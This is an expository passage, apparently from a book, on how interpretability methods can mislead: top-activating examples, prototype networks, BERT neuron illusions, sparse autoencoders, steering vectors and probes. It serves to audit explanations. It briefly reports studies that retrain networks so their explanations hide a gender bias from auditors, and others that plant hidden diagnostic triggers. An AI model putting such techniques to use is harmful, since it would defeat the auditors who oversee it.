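Someone who controls a network can also change its top-activating examples. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, to keep its outputs the same while pushing each channel's activations towards zero on the ten photographs that had activated it most.

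When they applied this to every channel in the fifth layer, other photographs, often of quite different things, replaced nearly all of the original top examples. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2 percent. Changing the whole layer matters because a manipulator could replace a single channel's top examples by switching the channel off, which lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points because the network hardly needs it. The layer as a whole still has to pass on the information that the classifier uses. The researchers also found little sign that the channels had merely exchanged roles.

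In another version, they retrained the network to push photographs of goldfish to the top of many channels' lists. The rest of each list changed less. On a scale where 1 means the order of the photographs is unchanged and 0 means the old and new orders are unrelated, the average was 0.65. Goldfish did excite these channels most after the retraining, so the examples correctly showed what produced the strongest response. They were misleading because much of the channels' behaviour on other photographs had not changed.

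The manipulation can also hide a bias from an auditor who judges the network by its units' top examples. Nanfack and colleagues retrained the network so that photographs of men and women excited 200 of its units more equally. Those units' top examples then looked more balanced, but the network's accuracy and its unequal treatment of men and women in the final predictions barely changed.

When Nanfack and colleagues attacked the fifth layer, the synthetic images hardly changed. One channel's visualization still suggested cats when most of its top examples were goldfish. But Nanfack and colleagues did not try to alter the synthetic images, so this does not show that such images are harder to manipulate. In the networks that Geirhos and colleagues built, the synthetic images changed and the responses to photographs stayed the same. An auditor who compared the synthetic images with the photographs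 would notice a conflict in either case, though someone who manipulated both could make them agree.

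## Do prototype networks decide for the reasons their prototypes show?

Prototype explanations show pieces of real photographs, so they avoid the main weakness of feature visualizations. They can still fail, because patches whose vectors are close in latent space may not look alike to a person, and the box drawn on a photograph may not contain what caused the match.

### From a photograph to a weighted sum

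ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image network, called the backbone, without its last layer. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the backbone outputs a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, called latent patches, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each position in the grid corresponds roughly to a 32-by-32-pixel square of the photograph.

The network then measures the distance d from each latent patch to each prototype and converts it into a similarity:

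similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 with the head prototype of its own species and 1.447 with that of Brewer's sparrow. If we ignore ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

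Training has three stages:

1. The backbone and the prototypes train together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, there is a penalty if no patch of a photograph lies near a prototype of the right species, and another if a patch lies near a prototype of a wrong one.
2. Each prototype moves to the nearest latent patch from a training photograph of its species. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only a little, photographs that the network had classified correctly by a wide enough margin keep their labels.
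3. The weights of the last layer adjust. They start at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other species, and this stage pushes the negative ones towards zero.

The score of a species is the weighted sum of the photograph's similarities to the prototypes. For example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype and 4.392 to a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two add 10.891 to the woodpecker score. On cropped photographs of birds, this design was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six backbones.

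*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable. The last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful and representative parts of the data. The design guarantees the simple sum and the dependence on prototypes, but not that the prototypes are meaningful, because training rewards only correct labels and suitable distances between vectors.

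### Close vectors, different patches

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a prototype network's explanation is understandable only if the same patches are similar to both the network and a person. They found cases where patches were similar only to the network and cases where they were similar only to a person.

In one experiment, researchers trained three ProtoPNets with different backbones to recognize birds. They chose photographs in which a head prototype matched the bird's head, then searched for small changes that would lower the prototype's similarity there and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. The method resembles activation maximization, except that no pixel value could change by more than 8/255, or about 3 percent of the range from black to white. After 40 steps, the head prototype matched the stomach, in one example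 even better than it had matched the head. The altered photographs looked unchanged to a person, and the network still labeled them correctly.

The experiment shows that a high similarity to a head prototype doesn't guarantee that a head is present. It doesn't show that explanations of ordinary photographs are usually wrong, because it used carefully designed noise, which can mislead most image networks and which an ordinary camera is very unlikely to produce.

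The other experiment is closer to what could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved those species' photographs as JPEG files at 20 percent quality before training. This kind of compression leaves traces that people barely notice, but here a network could use them to narrow the candidates from 200 species to 100.

They then tested the networks on photographs of the species whose images had been compressed. In the published examples, the compressed photographs matched their prototypes strongly, but the similarity was much lower for the originals. Accuracy was also lower on the originals. The two versions of each photograph looked nearly identical to a person, and the explanation didn't show that compression mattered.

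The criminality study could have had the same problem, since whether a photograph came from the police or the internet predicted its label. A prototype explanation would not have exposed this, because it would have shown two similar mouths even if file processing had made their vectors match.

### Birds classified by car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT, a prototype network with a vision transformer backbone, on the same 200 bird species. They then replaced each of its prototypes with the most similar vector they could find in photographs of cars, and trained the network for another ten rounds. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of birds from 13 other species.

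| Backbone | Accuracy with original prototypes | With prototypes from other bird species | With car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the best backbone, the network recognized birds by their similarity to parts of cars and lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. In one explanation, it matched the eye of a least auklet, a small seabird, to a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. With another prototype, it matched black wings to black car doors.

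This probably works because a prototype can serve as a landmark. Someone who knows their distance from three landmarks on a map can work out where they are, whatever the landmarks are, provided they are not in a straight line. Similarly, the similarities between a photograph's patches and 2,000 fixed vectors give a lot of information about where the patches lie in latent space, and the last layer can learn which locations belong to which species.

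Any user would notice the cars, but few would notice a prototype from the wrong species of bird. The experiment also shows that high accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes are meaningful, even in networks that nobody has altered. It does not show that the original bird prototypes were misleading.

The match between wings and car doors suggests that the network was comparing colours, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that confirmation bias can affect such interpretations.

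### What lies outside the box

To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5 percent of values. In a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, that is about 2,500 pixels, so the box would be about 50 pixels wide if they formed a square.

The box is inaccurate because each latent patch depends on more than the matching part of the photograph. A layer that combines 3 by 3 neighbouring positions makes each output depend on 9 input positions, and a second such layer makes each output depend on 25. The area grows faster after layers that shrink the grid. In a deep network, a latent patch can depend on the whole photograph.

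Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested how well the enlarged grid identifies the pixels that matter to the similarity. They removed up to 2 percent of a photograph, starting with the pixels the grid marked as most important, and measured how much of the similarity remained. If the grid was right, it should have dropped quickly.

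They compared the grid with two methods that trace the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. Smoothgrads averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the photograph, and PRP passes shares of the score back layer by layer. They also tested ProtoTree, which checks for prototypes one at a time and follows a branching path to a species.

The table gives the average share of the similarity that remained (lower is better), calculated from their results on test photographs for networks with a ResNet50 backbone.

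| Network and photographs | Enlarged grid | Smoothgrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71% | 66% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 70.5% | 68% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5% | 84% | 71% |

For ProtoTree on birds, removing the supposedly most important pixels left 95 percent of the similarity. The differences for ProtoPNet on birds are smaller, probably because of the cropping. When a bird fills most of the picture, even a poor method will usually mark some of the right pixels.

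Inaccurate marking can make a network look worse than it is. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how often less than 5 percent of the marked area was on the bird. With ProtoTree's own method, this was true of 35.4 percent of prototypes and 51.9 percent of matches in test photographs, so the network appeared to rely heavily on the background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5 percent. The test is lenient, since a patch passes even if 90 percent of it is background, but it shows that much of the apparent bias came from the way the patches were drawn. Inaccurate marking can also make a network look better than it is. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which imprecise boxes hid a network's reliance on an irrelevant mark in the images.

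Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, drew the box around the highest 10 percent of values. They then changed only the pixels outside it, searching for the changes that would most reduce the similarity to the best-matching prototype. If the box contains everything that matters, such changes should have no effect.

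| Network | Similarity lost | Change in the box's location | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |

The change in location is one minus the ratio of the area the old and new boxes share to the total area they cover. For two boxes of equal size, a change of 24 percent means they still share about 86 percent of their area. With ProtoPNet, an average of 13.5 prototypes from other species also came to match better than the prototype that had matched best.

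These numbers are close to the worst case, because the search was for the most damaging changes. Replacing a branch with some leaves would usually have less effect. But a viewer who sees a box around a bird's head will assume that the rest of the picture didn't affect the match, and for ProtoPNet that assumption can be quite wrong.

TesNet lost the least similarity. It has much the same structure as ProtoPNet but calculates similarity by projecting a latent patch onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them. Sacha and colleagues think this is the main reason for its stability, since removing TesNet's special training penalties made little difference.

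### Whether people see the likeness

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, people's similarity ratings agreed no better with ProtoPNet's scores than with ProtoTree's. ProtoPNet's rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in another, and neither differed significantly from zero.

In another task, participants looked for the first step in a ProtoTree explanation that they disagreed with. They correctly judged whether the prediction was right 52.8 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. They answered 86.5 percent of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so they understood how such a tree works but found the patches harder to judge than the logic.

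Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticize the design of these experiments. They argue that people understand rating scales differently, that rectangular boxes include areas that did not match, and that Kim and colleagues hid the similarity scores that the network uses. In their own experiments, which used photographs of birds, cars, and wild and domestic cats and dogs, they outlined the matching area more closely and asked for simpler choices.

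In the first task, participants judged whether a prototype showed a relevant part of the animal or car. In the second, other participants judged whether the prototype and the matching patch showed the same thing. In the third, participants saw the ten best-matching prototypes for a photograph and predicted the network's decision.

| Network | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Decisions predicted correctly |
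|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Nearly all of TesNet's prototypes looked sensible on their own, but people saw a likeness in fewer than half of its matches. A user who checks only whether the prototypes look reasonable will miss most of the problem. The similarity figures may be low because the vectors matched on something people don't notice, or because the outline marked the wrong part of the photograph. The second is possible because Davoodi and colleagues also relied on the networks' own similarity maps.

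Participants scored high when predicting ProtoPNet's decisions, but they also saw a class number next to each prototype. If seven of the ten prototypes belonged to class 12, someone could answer "12" without looking at the pictures. The 96 percent score is good evidence that people can follow the weighted sum, but not that they understand why the patches matched.

Davoodi and colleagues also left out photographs for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the network's decision. This affected ProtoPool most. With only its ten best-matching prototypes, it made the same decision as the full network for just 12 percent of photographs, and with a hundred, for 39 percent.

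### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to mark the right pixels. PRP does this without changing the network, so accuracy stays the same, but it takes more computation than enlarging a grid.

Sacha and colleagues changed the training instead. The network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the marked area hidden, and training penalizes differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in some training photographs. With both changes, the similarity that ProtoPNet lost in their test fell from 23.7 to 1.7 percent, and the change in the box's location fell from 24.0 to 8.5 percent. Accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed practically the same, at 76.5 percent. The extra pass made training take about 40 percent longer.

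The gain was much smaller for ProtoPool, which still lost 8.4 percent of its similarity, down from 11.2 percent. The training also targets almost exactly what the test measures. The training makes the box more trustworthy but does nothing to ensure that the patch in the box looks like the prototype.

To address that problem, Hoffmann and colleagues suggest training on photographs with deliberately misleading noise, or on more varied versions of them. They report that both make ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. If the problem is compression, a developer could compress some photographs of every species so that compression traces no longer predict the label, but the developer would have to suspect compression first.

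A network can also show several training patches for each prototype, an approach that *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) attributes to Ma and colleagues. If a black wing, a black tail and a black head all match the same prototype, a viewer can tell that the colour matters more than the wing. But in the compression experiment, extra patches would only have shown viewers more birds, because the traces the patches shared are hardly visible to people.

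*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a way to explain what a prototype responds to. As Xu-Darme and colleagues describe the method, it changes the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a photograph and measures how each change affects the photograph's similarity to the prototype. This can show whether the prototype responds to a wing's colour, its shape or both. The method can't identify a property that nobody thought to change, and because it changes the whole photograph, it doesn't show which part matters.

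Another idea is to turn the prototype's vector back into pixels instead of showing a patch from a photograph. An earlier prototype network by Li and colleagues did this with a decoder, a second network trained to reconstruct images. According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural images, which is why they chose real patches. Even a better decoder would add details that aren't in the vector, as a strong prior does in feature visualization.

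### How newer designs compare

PIP-Net, a newer design, trains its prototypes to match more closely what people see. It is given two altered versions of the same photograph, for example with different colours, and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. Each channel of the backbone's output acts as a prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. A softmax encourages every patch to belong to only one prototype. The last layer has no negative weights, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class.

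Schlinge and colleagues compared PIP-Net with ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, using the same backbone for all three. They counted a prototype as active in a photograph if its similarity was more than a tenth of the highest one. These are their results for birds:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in the network | Active prototypes per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
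| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

An explanation with 1,348 prototypes is too long to read, but ProtoPNet is simpler than this number suggests. About 99.3 percent of the 400,000 weights in its last layer were practically zero. The remaining 2,800 or so average about 14 per species, so most active prototypes have almost no effect on any given species' score.

PIP-Net's prototypes were also the most stable when the researchers slightly changed the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness of the photographs and added noise and compression. Its training is meant to make such changes harmless. But the areas marked for PIP-Net and ProtoPool overlapped the background more than those for ProtoPNet, perhaps because PIP-Net and ProtoPool share prototypes between species, and many species have the same sky or leaves behind them.

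Chen and colleagues suggested removing ProtoPNet's background prototypes after training. When Schlinge and colleagues did this, accuracy on birds fell from 70.2 to 69.1 percent, which they interpret as a sign that these prototypes still contributed to decisions. The evidence is weak, because accuracy differed by more than that between repeated runs of the same network, and removing the prototypes slightly raised accuracy on one of the other datasets.

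The three networks may also perform differently in their original form. Schlinge and colleagues say that their training conditions were not ideal, and they gave PIP-Net a grid of 7 by 7 patches instead of its usual 28 by 28. Greater stability also does not protect against deliberate manipulation. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets for medical images to change their diagnosis in response to a hidden trigger that the explanation did not reveal. The comparison by Schlinge and colleagues had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would see a likeness in more than 43 percent of PIP-Net's matches, the share they accepted for TesNet.

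## Can top-scoring examples and averaged activations mislead too?

Researchers often explain a unit of a language model by listing the texts that activate it most. They explain a trait such as honesty by averaging the model's activations over texts that show it. Both methods use real texts, but the top texts are extremes from one dataset, and the averaged vector is a class average.

### A neuron with three meanings

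BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, each the output of one neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, fed it 624,712 sentences from four datasets and listed the ten sentences from each dataset that excited a given neuron most. In three of the datasets, the top sentences for neuron 221 had the following in common:

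| Dataset | Number of sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering collection | 58,645 | Events, with the date at the start |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Characters taking out an object, such as a business card |

Someone who saw only the Quora list would have concluded that the neuron detects song titles. Many other neurons behaved similarly, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

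Two annotators examined each list without knowing whether it belonged to a neuron or was a random set of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' lists and in 14 percent of the random sets. They also found one in 82 percent of the lists for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 neurons. Chance rarely produces such a clear pattern, but finding one in a neuron's list isn't evidence that the neuron has a special role in the network.

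To see how one quantity can have such different extremes, suppose each sentence is a village and the neuron's activation is the village's longitude. Norway's easternmost villages are on the Arctic coast, while Italy's are in the warm south. Each country's list of easternmost villages is consistent because neighbouring villages share a climate, and someone who saw only the Norwegian list might conclude that longitude measures cold.

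Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. The four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's latent space, so a simple classifier could tell them apart. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and the top sentences were closer neighbours when annotators saw a pattern than when they didn't. The researchers also attribute the patterns partly to the annotators' imagination, since one annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

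The 1 percent of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48 percent of the top places, but these outliers don't explain the problem. It remained when the researchers left out the furthest 1 percent, or even the furthest 10 percent. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their work may avoid the problem. They studied neurons whose output weights raise the probability of one particular word, such as "go", using texts from The Pile, a collection that mixes code, books and academic writing. Each of their 50 sets of top examples came from at least two parts of the collection, and 37 came from three to five. They acknowledge that a neuron could still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text. The output weights are the stronger safeguard because they don't depend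 on which texts a researcher chooses.

### Pool table or horse

The choice of dataset matters just as much for image networks. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that recognizes scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. They applied NetDissect, which labels each unit with the kind of object that strongly excites it in a set of annotated photographs, to 123 units using two such sets, ADE20k and Pascal. The two sets produced very different labels for 60 of the units. Unit 239, for example, was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

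Units with two facets, which might respond to both pool tables and horses, don't explain most of the disagreements between the two datasets' labels. When Ramaswamy and colleagues scored units on the label from the other dataset, the score was usually below the threshold that NetDissect requires.

Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. When the researchers used Pascal to find which objects go along with the network's "corn field" decisions, dogs were among the most important. With ADE20k, the list contained fields, plants, sky and streetlights. This may be partly because dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's photographs but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k's.

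Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a dataset that resembles the network's training data, which shows what usually activates a unit. This is compatible with the advice to use several datasets, because a very different one can reveal that the unit's label fails on other kinds of data.

### Below the top of the list

Collecting top examples from many datasets still shows only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. In image networks, people who had seen a unit's most extreme photographs did much worse at recognizing photographs that activated it slightly less. A language model may process millions of words, so ten or twenty sentences are an even smaller part of what activates a unit.

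To cover a neuron's whole range of activation, Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted the sentences in each dataset by the neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often each word occurred in each group. If a word becomes steadily more common or steadily rarer through all five groups, the neuron's activation is related to that word at every level. If the five counts were in random order, they would rise or fall steadily only 1.7 percent of the time (2 of 120 possible orders).

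Within a single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9 percent, which is far more than chance would produce, since four independent coincidences would occur less than once in ten million pairs. So some neurons have a stable relation to certain words, but only about one in fourteen of the relations visible in a single dataset holds in all four.

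Most current work of this kind uses sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation vector x as a sum of many candidate features:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current text. One part of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates the strengths, most of which are zero. A single layer can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have one language model describe them and another test the descriptions.

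In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a test that includes weaker activations. They gave a language model up to 15 of a feature's top-activating texts and asked for a short description of the feature. Another copy of the model then used the description to decide which of 100 new texts activate the feature. Half of them did, at various strengths. For one common autoencoder design, trained on activations of the language model Gemma 2, these decisions were right 90 percent of the time on average.

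Descriptions written from the strongest activations thus often work for weaker ones too. However, a description could score 90 percent by handling all 50 inactive texts correctly and missing 10 of the 50 active ones, perhaps the weakest. The equal mix of active and inactive texts also makes the test easier than real use. Suppose a feature is active in one text out of a thousand, and its description fits every active text and 5 percent of the others. The description would score 97.5 percent on the test, but in ordinary use, the feature would be inactive in about 50 of every 51 texts that fit the description.

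### High scores for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues asked whether good descriptions show that a language model has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies are useless at predicting text.

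A large language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were ones that activated the feature. For the larger models, the trained and random versions had similar scores. This test checks only where a feature is active. Heap and colleagues mention an older test that compares predicted activation strengths with actual ones, but it takes much more computation.

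A control experiment suggests why random networks did so well. When each word got a new random input vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. In an ordinary random network, "cow" has the same input vector each time, and the random layers preserve enough of it for a feature to respond to "cow" and little else. A description such as "the word cow" is therefore correct and scores well, even though the network has learned nothing about cows.

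Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks do differ in the entropy of each feature's activation across different words. This entropy is 0 bits if one word accounts for all of the activation and 3 bits if eight words share it equally. In the trained models, it rose towards the later layers, as expected if later features respond to broader ideas. In the random models, it generally stayed lower. Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, since a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated words also scores 3 bits.

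Other results limit the finding. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues (2023) found clearly different scores for trained and random single-layer models. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their own smallest models. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because individual words already carry meaning and most of them are rare. They claim only that a high average score can't show that autoencoders find something extra in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing extra.

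Korznikov and colleagues left the language model as it was and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, each direction d had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Descriptions of this version's features were 88 percent accurate, compared with 90 percent for the normal autoencoder. They conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

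This is a fair criticism of the scores, but that version was less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction. Training could also adjust the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. When the researchers fixed the encoder's directions at random instead, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 70 percent.

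They found a clearer failure with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43 percent.

### Averages that steer a model

To make an averaged vector for a trait, researchers collect questions x, each with an answer y₊ that shows the trait and an answer y₋ that doesn't. They record the activations a in one layer for both answers and calculate

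v = average of a(x, y₊) − average of a(x, y₋).

This is a difference of class means, so it is a pattern rather than a filter. Researchers call it a steering vector when they add a multiple of it, λv, to the activations while the model answers a new question. If v represents honesty, for example, a positive λ should make an honest answer more likely. Steering is an intervention, so it can test more than a picture of an average can. But its average effect can hide large differences between questions.

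Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured these differences for 40 datasets and two language models, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Each question had two possible answers. They subtracted the unwanted answer's score from the wanted answer's score and measured how quickly this gap grew as they increased λ from −1.5 to 1.5.

The effect varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. If a vector raises the difference by 3 points for half of the questions and lowers it by 1 point for the other half, the average gain is 1 point. A researcher who reports only the average would call the vector a success, even though it makes the wanted answer less likely for half of the questions.

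Part of the variation came from how the researchers presented the answers. They had randomly assigned the letters A and B to the answers so that the letters would cancel out in the averaged activations. Even so, some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was A and others when it was B, and there was a similar bias between "yes" and "no". Balancing the letters in the data therefore doesn't ensure that the model responds to the vector in the same way for both.

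Vectors also tended to work less well when the researchers changed the prompt's instructions. But the datasets that worked well for Llama 2 mostly worked well for Qwen 1.5 too (rank correlation 0.77), so a vector's success seems to depend more on the trait and the examples than on the model.

### When the individual differences disagree

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) confirmed the reversals on 36 datasets, again with Llama 2. Steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

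They traced much of the difference in steering between datasets to the individual vectors being averaged. Each training question gives one such vector, the difference in activations a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋). When these vectors pointed in similar directions, steering was stronger and reversals were rarer. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering vector.

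An average exists even if the individual differences have nothing in common. Suppose 250 questions give 250 differences of equal length, all at right angles to each other. Their average has a cosine of 1/√250, or about 0.06, with each of them, so it is nearly at right angles to them all. It would be exactly at right angles to a new difference that was unrelated to the others.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer study, concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for many traits. The evidence fits this explanation, but the same results could also arise if a dataset mixed several traits, each with its own straight direction. Tan and colleagues had suggested both possibilities.

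Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the two classes:

‖v‖² / (total variance of class + and class −).

The average heights of Quetelet's two regiments are 30 centimetres apart, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in each, so this ratio is 900/50 = 18. If the averages were 5 centimetres apart, it would be 0.5. Across models, layers and datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with the strength of the steering effect, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation in that strength.

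A simulation by Bhattarai and Alhanai suggests why the ratio is useful. It used artificial activations with a known trait direction and many other features as noise. The higher the ratio, the closer the mean difference was to the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The evidence from real models is only correlational and comes entirely from multiple-choice questions. Researchers can use the ratio to identify vectors that are likely to fail, but not to repair them.

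### Accurate without the concept

Researchers also use such vectors to detect concepts, and often judge them by how accurately they separate examples with the concept from examples without it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show that this accuracy can prove very little. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses the activations of the image network ResNet50 to decide whether a photograph contains the object. On average, the probes were 81 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

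They then collected photographs that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a new probe to detect these mistakes. None of the new probe's training photographs contained the object, yet the probe detected it with 74 percent accuracy. Its vector had an average cosine of 0.62 with the original probe's vector, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms.

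A probe can reach most of the usual accuracy without learning what distinguishes the object from things that resemble it or appear alongside it. The original probes may still have detected more than scenery, because a photograph that a horse probe wrongly accepts might show a cow, which also has legs and fur.

To measure how much the background mattered, the researchers cut out the objects and placed them on random backgrounds. They tested the probes, the differences between class means, and vectors trained to match the object's outline in the photograph.

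| How the vector was made | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference of class means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Matching the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The accuracy of the difference of class means fell almost to chance on the edited photographs. Some of the loss may come from the editing, which can make a photograph look unnatural, but the vectors trained on outlines lost only about 4 points on the same photographs. Those vectors were much less accurate than the difference of class means on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

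More training examples improved the linear classifiers but not the differences of class means. Suppose grass appears in 99 of 100 photographs of horses and in no photographs without horses. The one horse without grass lowers the grass component of the mean difference only from 1 to 0.99, because an average counts every photograph equally. A classifier that gets this horse wrong can shift weight from the grass to the animal.

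## Which checks catch a misleading picture?

Each failure described so far has a check that can expose it, but no single check can expose them all. A picture may depend on the right network and still show a cue the network doesn't use, or show one cue it does use and leave out several others. In this table, a picture fails a check when the check exposes the problem in the first column.

| Failure | Check | What failing shows | What passing leaves open |
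|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden subgroups | Report the spread and cluster the inputs before averaging | The average blends groups that differ | The groups may differ in something the clustering did not measure |
| Alignment artifacts | Align noise or unrelated pictures in the same way | The procedure can produce the picture by itself | The procedure may still exaggerate a real likeness |
| Confounds | Train a classifier to separate inputs with the same label but different sources | A network could use the source instead of the subject | There may be confounds that nobody recorded |
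| Picture independent of the network | Randomize the weights or shuffle the labels, and remake the picture | A network that has learned nothing useful gives much the same picture | The picture may depend on the network and still show the wrong cue |
| Unused cues | Change the cue in real inputs and measure the output | The cue makes no difference while the other cues are present | Other cues may matter more |
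| Missing facets | Use the picture to predict responses to unseen inputs | Something outside the picture affects the response | The test inputs may lack rare facets |
| Abnormal processing | Feed the picture back and compare its activations with those of real inputs | The network handles the picture unlike real inputs | A realistic picture may contain a cue that the unit ignores |
| Dependence on the dataset | Remake the picture with other datasets | The interpretation holds only for some kinds of input | Yet another dataset may disagree |

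### Spread, clusters and random groups

The easiest checks need only the inputs. A researcher can print, alongside the class average, a picture of the standard deviation at each pixel. For the cows facing left and right, the standard deviation will be high at both ends of the picture, where some photographs show a head and others don't.

The researcher can then divide the class into clusters and average each one. Clustering always returns groups, even when the data has none, as Galton found with his random bundles of portraits, so the researcher needs to compare the result with clusters from data without groups. If a single bell curve is cut in half at its mean, the averages of the halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the variance within each half is 36 percent of the original. Two clusters are evidence of two groups only if the variance within them is clearly below 36 percent.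 Photographs involve many measurements at once, so for them the researcher can make the comparison by running the same clustering on artificial data with the same average and covariances but no groups.

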